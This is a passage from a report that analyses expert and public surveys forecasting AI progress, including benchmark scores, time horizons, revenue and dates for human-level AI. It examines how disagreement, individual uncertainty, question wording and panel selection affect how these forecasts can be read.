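| Public concern | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| RE-Bench | Close to 0 |
| FrontierMath | Close to 0 |

SWE-bench and OSWorld do not fit the assumption. On each, more than 85 percent of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, even though the median forecast was noticeably off, so the ranges must have been wide compared with the differences between forecasts. These two questions probably belong between public concern and RE-Bench, but the coverage figures are not enough to confirm this.

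Cybench and FrontierMath allow the most direct comparison because both are scored as the percentage of problems solved. The estimated standard deviation of the forecasts is between 21 and 37 points for Cybench and about 25 for FrontierMath. Although disagreement was similar, the median forecast missed by 20 points on Cybench and by 0.7 on FrontierMath. The spread therefore gave little reason to trust the FrontierMath median more than the Cybench median.

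Two small panels on Metaculus answered questions copied from the survey. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), the combined forecast of seven people had a median of $15.7 billion, with the middle half from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. In Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025), ten people from a student AI safety group at Harvard gave a median of 1.45 on RE-Bench, with the middle half from 1.20 to 1.65. Both outcomes fell just outside these middle ranges.

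| | Top of the range divided by bottom | Factor by which the median missed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| RE-Bench | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On these two questions, the wider range went with the larger miss. But the ranges are pooled, so they don't measure disagreement alone, and a pattern across two questions could easily arise by chance. The size of a miss also depends on the panel as well as the question. The students, who answered in February 2025 after the survey had closed, missed by 0.32, while the survey's median missed by 0.03.

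Even a full set of quartiles for all seven questions could prove little about whether spread tracks error. With only seven questions, the rank correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level. That threshold also assumes the questions are independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the seven would provide only as much information as about 1.75 independent questions. Data like these could be consistent with a strong relation between spread and error or with none.

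### Why people with different timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the early group had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 and the late group 0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores on the survey's leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39 percent of the time (p = 0.39).

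That p-value alone does not show that the groups were equally skilled, but it implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the true difference was probably between 0.09 in favour of the early group and 0.24 in favour of the late one. Both figures are small compared with the differences between individuals.

Two groups can make different forecasts and still be equally accurate. When the overall median is close to the outcome, one group's forecast can be too high and the other's too low by the same amount. The 2025 benchmark results therefore do not show which group was right about the near future, much less about the long run.

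Much of the disagreement may be about what benchmark scores mean. Two people can expect the same score on a programming test and still disagree about how soon AI will replace programmers, if one thinks real work is much messier than the test. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey and expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament also made similar short-run forecasts while disagreeing about the threat from AI.

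People who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. This weakens an inference that AI Futures Project mentions but calls naive, that the panel's good benchmark forecasts suggest human-level AI is on track for 2030, the panel's median date, because the same argument would support the later dates too.

### The 2026 edition so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions refer to the end of 2026, so the final results were not yet known in early December.

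In one question, respondents forecast how many months it would take for AI models' time horizon to double. The time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete about half the time. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the doubling time is calculated by fitting a line through all the record-setting models of a twelve-month period, which reduces the effect of any one unusual measurement. At one point in 2026, the middle half of the market's forecast ran from about 3.2 to 4.8 months. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over a year the faster rate multiplies the time horizon by almost 14 and the slower one by less than 6.

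Early signs suggest faster progress than at least some forecasters expected. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who was by then working at METR, now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the AI Futures Project had expected.

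By August the evidence varied more by subject. Cotra checked ten forecasts about specific tasks in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent sooner than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, after several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and event planning were roughly on schedule, and nobody had reported an AI planning a whole wedding. The questions were Cotra's, not the survey's, and a mid-year check has the same bias towards early arrivals as the 2016 list of tasks.

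Revenue may again be the hardest outcome to score. Cotra's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annualised revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. If the three companies earned more than 63 percent of that, they had passed Cotra's median six months early. But when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Two forecasters with the same view of the market could therefore give different answers if they assumed different accounting methods.

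The effect of AI on programmers' speed is even harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff estimated an average speedup of 4 times. Because estimates of the current speedup differ this much, some of the disagreement about the end of the year will come from disagreement about AI's current abilities.

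## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

Little more than a third of the AI Digest survey's respondents gave a range with each forecast, which makes their individual uncertainty hard to compare with their disagreement. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every member gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile on most numerical questions, so the two can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years.

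The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so they probably thought more about their answers than Hypermind's poorly paid crowd did.

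The scoring rule rewards honest percentiles. For the 75th percentile, a respondent loses 0.75 points for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 0.25 for every unit by which it falls short. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 25 percent chance that the outcome will exceed their forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit would reduce their loss by 0.75 points a quarter of the time and increase it by 0.25 points the rest of the time. The expected reduction and increase are both about 0.19 points, so the respondent gains nothing on average by changing the forecast. For the 25th percentile, the two penalties are reversed, and for the median, both are 0.5.

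The experts who agreed to join differ from those the institute invited. Murphy and colleagues report that 28 percent of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8 percent of those who answered, compared with 18 percent of those invited. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, which did not change the experts' median on the typical question. But weighting can only correct for traits the institute has recorded, and it has no record of what the people who declined think about AI.

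Surveying the same people again avoids a problem with the economic surveys, whose averages can change because different forecasters respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two ratings that panelists gave, about nine months apart, of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On the scale they used, credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved, but the institute considers the question too subjective to score, so nobody will be able to tell whether they converged on the right number.

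### Splitting the variation in two

The institute divides the total variation in the panel's beliefs into individual uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose three experts forecast the percentage of problems AI will solve on a test.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 14.8 | 220 |
| Expert B | 45 | 50 | 55 | 7.4 | 55 |
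| Expert C | 55 | 70 | 85 | 22.2 | 495 |

The calculation first fits a curve to each expert's three numbers. This example uses bell curves, whose quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so Expert A's standard deviation is 10/0.674, or 14.8. The institute uses beta curves for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and gamma curves for those with a limit at only one end, such as sums of money.

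Averaging the three curves gives the pooled distribution. The law of total variance then splits its variance exactly:

variance of the pooled distribution = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The experts' variances average 256.7. The experts' means are 30, 50 and 70, which lie 20, 0 and 20 points from the overall mean, so the variance of the means is (400 + 0 + 400)/3 = 266.7. The pooled distribution's variance is the sum of the two, 523.4, which gives a standard deviation of 22.9 points. Individual uncertainty accounts for 49 percent of the pooled variance and disagreement for 51 percent.

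Murphy and colleagues found the same split, 49 to 51, for their experts across all the questions that asked for percentiles. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37 percent. In forecasts of driverless taxis' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, for example, the public disagreed slightly less than the experts but were much more confident. The typical member of the public gave a range of 15 percentage points, from 5 to 20 percent, while the middle half of the public's medians covered 24 points. The typical expert gave a range of 27 points, and the middle half of the experts' medians covered 30.

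The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement also changes with the forecast horizon. Panelists forecast the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI. For 2025, the experts' pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 65 percent of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53 percent of the variance. Both components grew in absolute terms, but disagreement grew faster.

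| Working hours assisted by AI | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty, points | 4.6 | 16.0 |
| Disagreement, points | 3.4 | 15.1 |

Euro-area forecasters sometimes disagreed less about economic growth five years ahead than one year ahead, because most expected growth to return to a familiar long-run rate. Forecasters have no such rate for the use of AI at work.

The institute's survey listed the current share of working hours as 2 percent, a figure from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4 percent. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one. The outdated baseline may again have caused an error shared by the whole panel.

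All these shares are calculated from variances, which depend heavily on the tails of each expert's curve, but the experts forecast only their quartiles. Murphy and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable in the tails. In the example above, replacing the bell curves with Laplace curves, which have the same quartiles but fatter tails, multiplies each expert's variance by 1.9. Individual uncertainty would then account for 65 percent of the total instead of 49. The effect is limited for percentages, which cannot go below 0 or above 100, but amounts of money can have very long upper tails.

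### What the split implies about accuracy

The split describes what the experts believe and, like the spread of answers, does not reveal an error they all share. It can, however, show whether the panel's ranges are consistent with one another. Over many questions, the average squared error of individual forecasters should equal the variance they state, if their ranges are about right. The identity for squared errors from the start of the report then gives

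expected squared error of the mean forecast = individual uncertainty − disagreement

with both terms measured as variances. For the experts this is 49 − 51, or −2 percent of the total variance. A squared error cannot be negative. Even if the true split is closer to 50 to 50, the experts' ranges can be wide enough only if their average forecast is nearly perfect. For the public the result is −26 percent, so their ranges must be too narrow if the fitted curves are right.

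That conclusion depends on the curves used. With tails as fat as those of the Laplace curves, the experts' result would be clearly positive, and even the public's would be slightly above zero. The calculation is still a useful warning, because panel members who disagree with each other as much as they doubt their own forecasts have allowed for almost no shared error, and the cases so far suggest that AI forecasters should allow for a lot of it.

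Pooling their distributions adds width mainly because averaging does not account for forecasters knowing different things, which has little to do with shared errors. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. For example, suppose two people each see one of two fair coins, and a prize is paid only if both show heads. Anyone who sees heads gives the prize a 50 percent chance, and anyone who sees tails gives it no chance, so both people are perfectly calibrated. Their average, however, is too cautious. It is 25 percent when only one coin shows heads, although the prize is then never paid, and 50 percent when both do, although the prize is then certain.

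Pooled ranges are too wide for the same reason. In a well-calibrated panel with a split of 60 to 40, the squared error of the mean forecast averages 20 percent of the pooled variance, so the pooled standard deviation is about 2.2 times the typical error of that forecast. If the members are overconfident instead, the extra width from pooling may partly offset their narrow ranges. The pooled range could then be about right, but we would need many resolved questions to check.

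### Why the experts disagree

Mixing professions doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, even though people often portray economists as sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies as enthusiastic. The institute compared all six pairs of the four professions on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly means faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference.

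Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the 5 percent threshold. The extra 12 mean little, because the comparisons are not independent. The same people appear in all of them, and many of the 68 forecasts are different percentiles or dates for the same question.

The tests could have missed real differences between professions, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, but probably not differences large enough to explain the disagreement. With about 75 people in each profession, a comparison would usually detect a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations. A difference of that size between two groups accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation among their members. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore among people in the same profession.

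Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts. The institute found no significant difference between the two groups on 69 percent of the forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress, sometimes much less. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. The exception was medicine, where superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45 percent of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25 percent.

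The panel's written explanations show more clearly what divides the experts. Many start from the same facts but extrapolate differently. One expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five, while another considered progress over the past three years immense and expected the next five to be similar. On FrontierMath, optimists expected scores to rise faster as they approached 50 percent, while pessimists thought the fastest gains had already passed.

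Experts also disagreed about whether today's language models can do original work or only recombine what they have learned, and about how much weight to give AI companies' statements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Experts who expected success often cited his statement as strong evidence, while most doubters dismissed it or did not mention it.

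These explanations are suggestive, but the institute has not measured how much of the disagreement each one accounts for, and people may choose a number first and find reasons for it afterward. If much of the disagreement comes from differences in extrapolation, the spread of answers would mainly reflect the different methods experts apply to the same public record, and would not be evidence about information missing from that record.

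### Forecasts that can be checked

Murphy and colleagues planned to assess each group's accuracy as questions resolve. Most of the panel's forecasts concern 2027 or later, but some of the early ones can already be at least partly checked.

| Question | Asked in | Expert median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Mid-2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
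| Longest software task done with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours, reached in May |
| AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Late summer 2025 | 20% | Proof in November 2026 |

FrontierMath is the only one of the four whose forecast date has passed. Fewer than a quarter of the experts gave a median as high as the 40.7 percent that Epoch AI recorded. Applying the institute's scoring rule to the typical expert's three percentiles (23.3, 31 and 41.3) gives a total penalty of

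0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 9.4

The public's typical percentiles were 20, 27 and 35, which give a penalty of 16.3. The experts did much better, mainly because their ranges reached high enough. A forecaster who expected the score to stay at 19 percent and gave that number for all three percentiles would have had a penalty of 32.6.

The experts' forecasts were not clearly better than a straight-line extrapolation. The best score had risen from 1 percent in June 2024 to 19 percent in April 2025, and a straight line through those two points reaches about 34 percent at the end of 2025. Entering 34 for all three percentiles would have received a penalty of about 10 points, nearly the same as the typical expert's. However, two points are a thin basis for a line, and it is easy to pick a good one in hindsight.

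The later FrontierMath forecasts will be harder to score. The institute's rules require scoring on the original April 2025 problems even if the benchmark changes, and Epoch AI has since corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems. If, for example, the recorded answer to one original problem in ten is wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score 90 percent. The middle half of the experts' medians for 2030 runs from 60 to 90 percent, so the errors could affect who appears to have been right.

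The experts were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the latest problems, so the 2026 outcome will be at least that. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

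A commenter on the institute's post pointed out how few problems were involved. The latest set had 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the 19-point miss amounts to about three problems. The question also asks for the best score by any model, so a lucky run by one model can raise the result. The forecast was still clearly too low, but the size of the miss is a poor measure of how much the experts had misjudged AI.

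The task-length question uses METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time instead of half the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year, eight months away, was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, doubling the record in under three weeks.

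Unless METR revises its estimate, the record cannot fall, so the experts' median could turn out at most 0.3 hours too high, but it could be too low by any amount. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months. If the record kept that pace after May, it would end the year at about 6.6 hours. But one new model is weak evidence of the pace, because the record rises in jumps and this model may have been ahead of the trend.

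The experts' longer forecast does not fit well with their shorter one. They expected models to reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which implies doubling about every three years after doubling every seven months in 2026. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which requires a milder slowdown, and the public expected it in 2037.

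The three groups' medians for the end of 2026 differed by only half an hour. That agreement did not indicate that a model released during the survey would bring the record almost to the forecast level, just as close agreement among Hypermind's forecasters had not indicated that Minerva was coming.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the rules for counting it

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered a survey that asked whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one.

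| By the end of | Expert median (%) | Middle half of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 3 to 20 |
| 2030 | 20 | 10 to 50 |
| 2040 | 60 | 30 to 81 |

In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The median expert's forecast for 2027 was 10 percent, which implies about a 5 percent chance of a solution within 14 months if the probability is spread evenly over the period.

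That comparison is unfair to some of the experts, because the question required more than AI finding a proof. The answer is yes only if, by the date in the question, the Clay institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solvers could probably not have produced it without AI.

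The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and it took more than seven years for the one problem solved so far. Many experts who gave low probabilities cited this delay and considered success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The criteria require a report rather than a prize, so the institute could confirm the proof much sooner than these experts assumed. An expert who gave 5 percent may therefore have doubted AI's ability, or may have had little doubt about it but expected the institute to be slow.

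The median expert's Brier scores (lower is better) depend on the same committee. The table gives these scores assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is the first problem to count.

| When the Clay institute confirms the proof | Score on the 2027 question | Score on the 2030 question |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Between 2028 and 2030 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| After 2030 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

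The experts' forecasts can look almost perfect or badly wrong when judged against the same mathematical achievement. The date of the proof is the relevant evidence for whether they underestimated AI, but nobody asked them to forecast it.

The wide middle half for 2030 also differs in kind from the other spreads in this section. The outcome of a numerical question can fall inside the range of answers, but a yes-or-no question ends at 0 or 100 percent, which is nearly always outside the range, so the coverage test does not apply. Each probability already expresses its author's uncertainty, so the distance from 10 to 50 percent shows that the experts disagreed about how uncertain to be. Some of that disagreement was about the rules. A single success cannot show which of them was right, though it favours a forecast of 50 percent over one of 10 percent by a factor of five.

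### When the wording changes what an answer means

The most quoted result of the first surveys was that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. The institute had described three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in months or less.

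Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists will, at the end of 2030, choose each world as the best match for what has happened. The institute's first report presented the average answer for each world as its probability, although the survey had not asked respondents to estimate that.

titotal explained the problem most fully in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecast of how many people will vote for something differs from the probability that it will happen. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may give that candidate a 90 percent chance of victory. Similarly, two experts who expect 30 percent of the panel to choose the slow world would both enter 30, even if one was nearly certain of that figure and the other was little more than guessing.

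A short calculation shows how far the two numbers can differ. Let p be an expert's probability for the rapid world. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if that world arrived, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The share that the expert should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

The answer equals p only if the future panel is unanimous and right, so that a is 100 percent and b is 0. If a is instead 60 percent and b is 20 percent, because people in 2030 still disagree about what counts as rapid, an answer of 23 percent means that p is 7.5 percent. If a is 50 percent and b is 0, the same answer means that p is 46 percent.

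The formula also assumes that experts report an average. Suppose an expert sees a 20 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and an 80 percent chance that nobody will. The expert should answer 20 percent if asked for the average share, but 0 if asked for the median. The institute scores most forecasts of a single number by their squared error, which rewards reporting the average, but respondents may not have realized this.

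The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid world. The reader who first raised the issue wrote in a comment on titotal's post that the institute had already agreed to another correction. Respondents had chosen the best match among three worlds, so even if the figure had been a probability, it would have been the probability that the rapid world is the closest of the three, not that everything in its description comes true.

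The error still matters after the correction for anyone using disagreement to measure uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' answers for the rapid world ran from 10 to 30 percent. Some of that spread must come from different expectations about AI, but some may come from different guesses about how strictly colleagues will judge it, and some from experts treating the question as if it asked for a probability. The published answers are not enough to separate these causes.

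A small change to the wording removes much of the ambiguity. In its 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Experts were still forecasting the panel's verdict, but their answers were probabilities. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050.

The institute could not fix some questions. It dropped one about AI use in American schools because respondents had understood it in opposite ways. Their answers would have looked like strong disagreement about the future of education.

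In early 2026, people disagreed about what a clear answer from the panel implies. The panel had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group.

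Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of the forecasters who gave early dates had also argued that the result would mean little. These forecasters noted that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment, and that developers get many attempts. If each of 100 evaluations had an independent 2 percent chance of beating the human score by luck, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would do so.

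Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the benchmark, but the quoted explanations support its reading. A superforecaster who thinks the test is easy to beat can give the same date as an expert who thinks AI will improve quickly. Two people who agree completely about AI can also give dates years apart if only one has noticed the test's weaknesses.

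## Dates for human-level AI

Few questions divide AI experts as much as when machines will match people at all their work. The coverage, ranking and size tests cannot be used here because they need a known outcome, and there is none yet. We can still check how the spread of dates changes when survey organisers reword the question, ask different people or ask again later.

### Two wordings, two dates

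AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. One version concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt. Grace and colleagues report the years in which the pooled distributions reach 10 and 50 percent probability.

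| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If the survey questions are read literally, the forecast date for occupations cannot be later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys.

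The dates also depend on the form of the answer. As with the narrower tasks, half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version), and half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version). The pooled curve for AI that can do every task reached 50 percent after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version and after 34 years in the fixed-years version.

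These gaps reflect the wording of the questions rather than uncertainty about the world. Respondents received their version at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs, and they were all forecasting the same future. In the common-error model, each wording adds its own shared error. If two wordings describe the same event, at least one of the two consensus dates must be wrong by at least half the gap. For tasks and occupations, half the gap is about 35 years. The gap is evidence of error, but it does not show which date is wrong or how uncertain anyone should be.

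Combining answers to differently worded questions would also inflate the spread. Adamczewski tabulated the answers of people who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| Years until a 50% chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Every occupation | 20 | 70 | 200 |

The wording accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in the combined answers if the logarithms of these answers follow bell curves and equal numbers of people answer each question. Adamczewski combined the two questions, along with both forms of answer, and got a median date of 2073. One reason was that readers tend to see only the earlier date. Of seven academic works that cited the 2023 survey and gave a date for either milestone, six reported only the date for tasks.

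### The case that the definitions differ

Grace and colleagues do not assume that the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is purely an effect of wording. An occupation may be more than the sum of its tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents also had to forecast when four specific occupations would be automated and name one likely to be among the last, which may have made them think of occupations that are hard to automate.

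Difficult cases seem to affect forecasts a great deal. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was an even chance that AI could do 90 percent of current human tasks in 25 years, and 99 percent in 50 years. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament gave a 50 percent chance of AI passing a demanding set of tests by 2060, but only a 13 percent chance by 2070 of AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. These two answers are compatible because passing the tests is the easier milestone.

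Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have associated occupations with physical work, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The occupations respondents named as likely to be among the last automated give little support to the first explanation, since the largest group was computer and mathematical jobs, followed by science. The second explanation is easier to believe. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models drafted and researchers checked, also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excludes.

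Even if the definitions differ in substance, the 69-year gap is between forecasts of two different events, so it still does not measure uncertainty about either. Different definitions also cannot explain the gap between 17 and 34 years, because both groups saw the same definition of the milestone.

Respondents may also disagree partly because they interpret the same question differently. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for full automation in 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. This would happen if some people were forecasting feasibility and others adoption, but a real division of opinion about AI would produce the same pattern. Answers about tasks were not so strongly divided.

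Wording effects justify some caution about the consensus, because people who had settled on a date would give the same one however they were asked. Adamczewski grants that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". But answers could be just as unstable for a date that was easy to predict, if respondents had never thought about it.

### Who answers

Since 2023, expert panels have given dates for different milestones. AI Digest's respondents used AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which Epoch AI interprets as including robotics.

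LEAP's experts forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For AGI to count as having arrived, more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and experts gave their dates on the assumption that it would.

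The AI Futures Project forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. AI research is only one kind of work, so this milestone should come earlier than the others.

| Panel | Asked in | Milestone | Median date |
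|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Every task | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI research | 2027 |

The AI Digest and AI Impacts surveys are the most comparable, since they used the same definition little more than a year apart, yet their dates differ by 17 years. Some of that gap may come from method, because the AI Impacts date is pooled across both forms of answer. But even the AI Impacts respondents who were asked for a number of years gave a median of 20, or 2043. Their 15th percentile was 7 years, or 2030, so only about 15 percent of them gave a date as early as the typical AI Digest respondent's.

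The median date for human-level AI is 2030 in AI Digest's survey and 2050 in LEAP's, even though LEAP's milestone excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks. Ninety percent of AI Digest's respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so anyone who used the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty would have considered LEAP's median date very unlikely. LEAP's condition that a majority must agree could delay its date by some years, but hardly by 20.

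LEAP's experts also gave 2039 and 2065 as the years by which AGI would have a 25 and a 75 percent chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates show how unsure the typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. The median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80 percent, so without that assumption the probabilities fall by a fifth, to 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a 50 percent chance by about 2057. This widens the gap between the panels further, though the calculation is rough because the 80 percent and the dates are medians that may not come from the same people.

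The AI Futures Project's date for AI research cannot fairly be compared with a date for nearly all office work. But Lifland and colleagues also give chances of 35 to 65 percent that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That standard is higher than LEAP's in most respects, but even their lowest probability is well above the 20 percent that the typical LEAP expert's forecast implies for 2039. News from between May and November explains little of this gap. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project member who expected the fastest progress, already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

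The choice of respondents affects the forecast date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three conferences and found that which conference they attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty. A panel recruited only there would therefore have given a narrower range than one recruited at all three, solely because of where its members were recruited.

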